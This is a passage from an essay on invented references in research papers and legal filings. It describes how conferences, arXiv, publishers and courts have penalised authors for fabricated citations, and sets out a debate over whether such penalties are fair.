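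For the deference view, this means a close connection to expert writing isn't enough if the experts have stopped checking what they cite. The damage so far is limited, since well over 99% of references in three of the four collections show no sign of invention. I think the risk is greatest on subjects with little literature, where models tend to invent more references and a few false entries make up a larger share of the record.

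Fake papers that do exist can end up supporting government policy. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* describes a review that cited at least five articles from paper mills. The US government then cited the review in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the conditions it links to the attack on the World Trade Center. The rule may still be right, but it rests partly on a review that relied on fake research. Nobody can read an invented article, so it can't supply false data in this way and can only make a claim look better supported than it is.

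### Penalties and checks

Conferences have become much stricter. ICLR rejects without review any submission that contains invented references. The chairs of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, found that over 100 papers they had already accepted cited nonexistent works. They used software to flag the references, had senior researchers confirm each one, and rejected the papers. EMNLP, another language technology conference, has arranged for GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, to screen every reference in every 2026 submission. An author whose paper contains a reference that nobody can verify may be barred for two years. NeurIPS has been more lenient. An independent analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers from its 2025 conference, and the NeurIPS board responded that it was "actively monitoring developments", according to the blog post *machine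 learning research is not serious research* (2026).

The preprint site arXiv will ban authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references, that they didn't check a model's output. After the ban, it will accept from them only papers that have already passed peer review elsewhere. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that experts on research integrity welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Publishers have also retracted some works, including a machine-learning book that, according to Tay, Springer Nature withdrew after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references.

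Courts mostly punish the person who signed the filing. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of his motion. Some courts now also ask for checks in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an amendment to one US state's court rules requiring filings to verify that the legal authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited".

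Researchers disagree about whether authors should be punished for false references. Sakai and colleagues argue that a false reference alone should not bring an immediate penalty, because the author may have copied it in good faith from Google Scholar. They would rather give authors software to check their references before submission. The ACL chairs hold authors responsible whether a person or a model made up the reference, because authors must confirm that every work they cite exists and is relevant. The chairs have the better argument about responsibility, since an author who copies an entry without opening the work is vouching for something she hasn't seen. But Sakai and colleagues' proposal would keep more false references out of print, because a warning before submission also helps authors who don't know they have made a mistake.

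Penalties for citing nonexistent works could also lead an author who gets a warning to replace the invented article with a real one she hasn't read, which may turn an invented citation into an unsupported one. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than invented ones, and none of these audits counted them.
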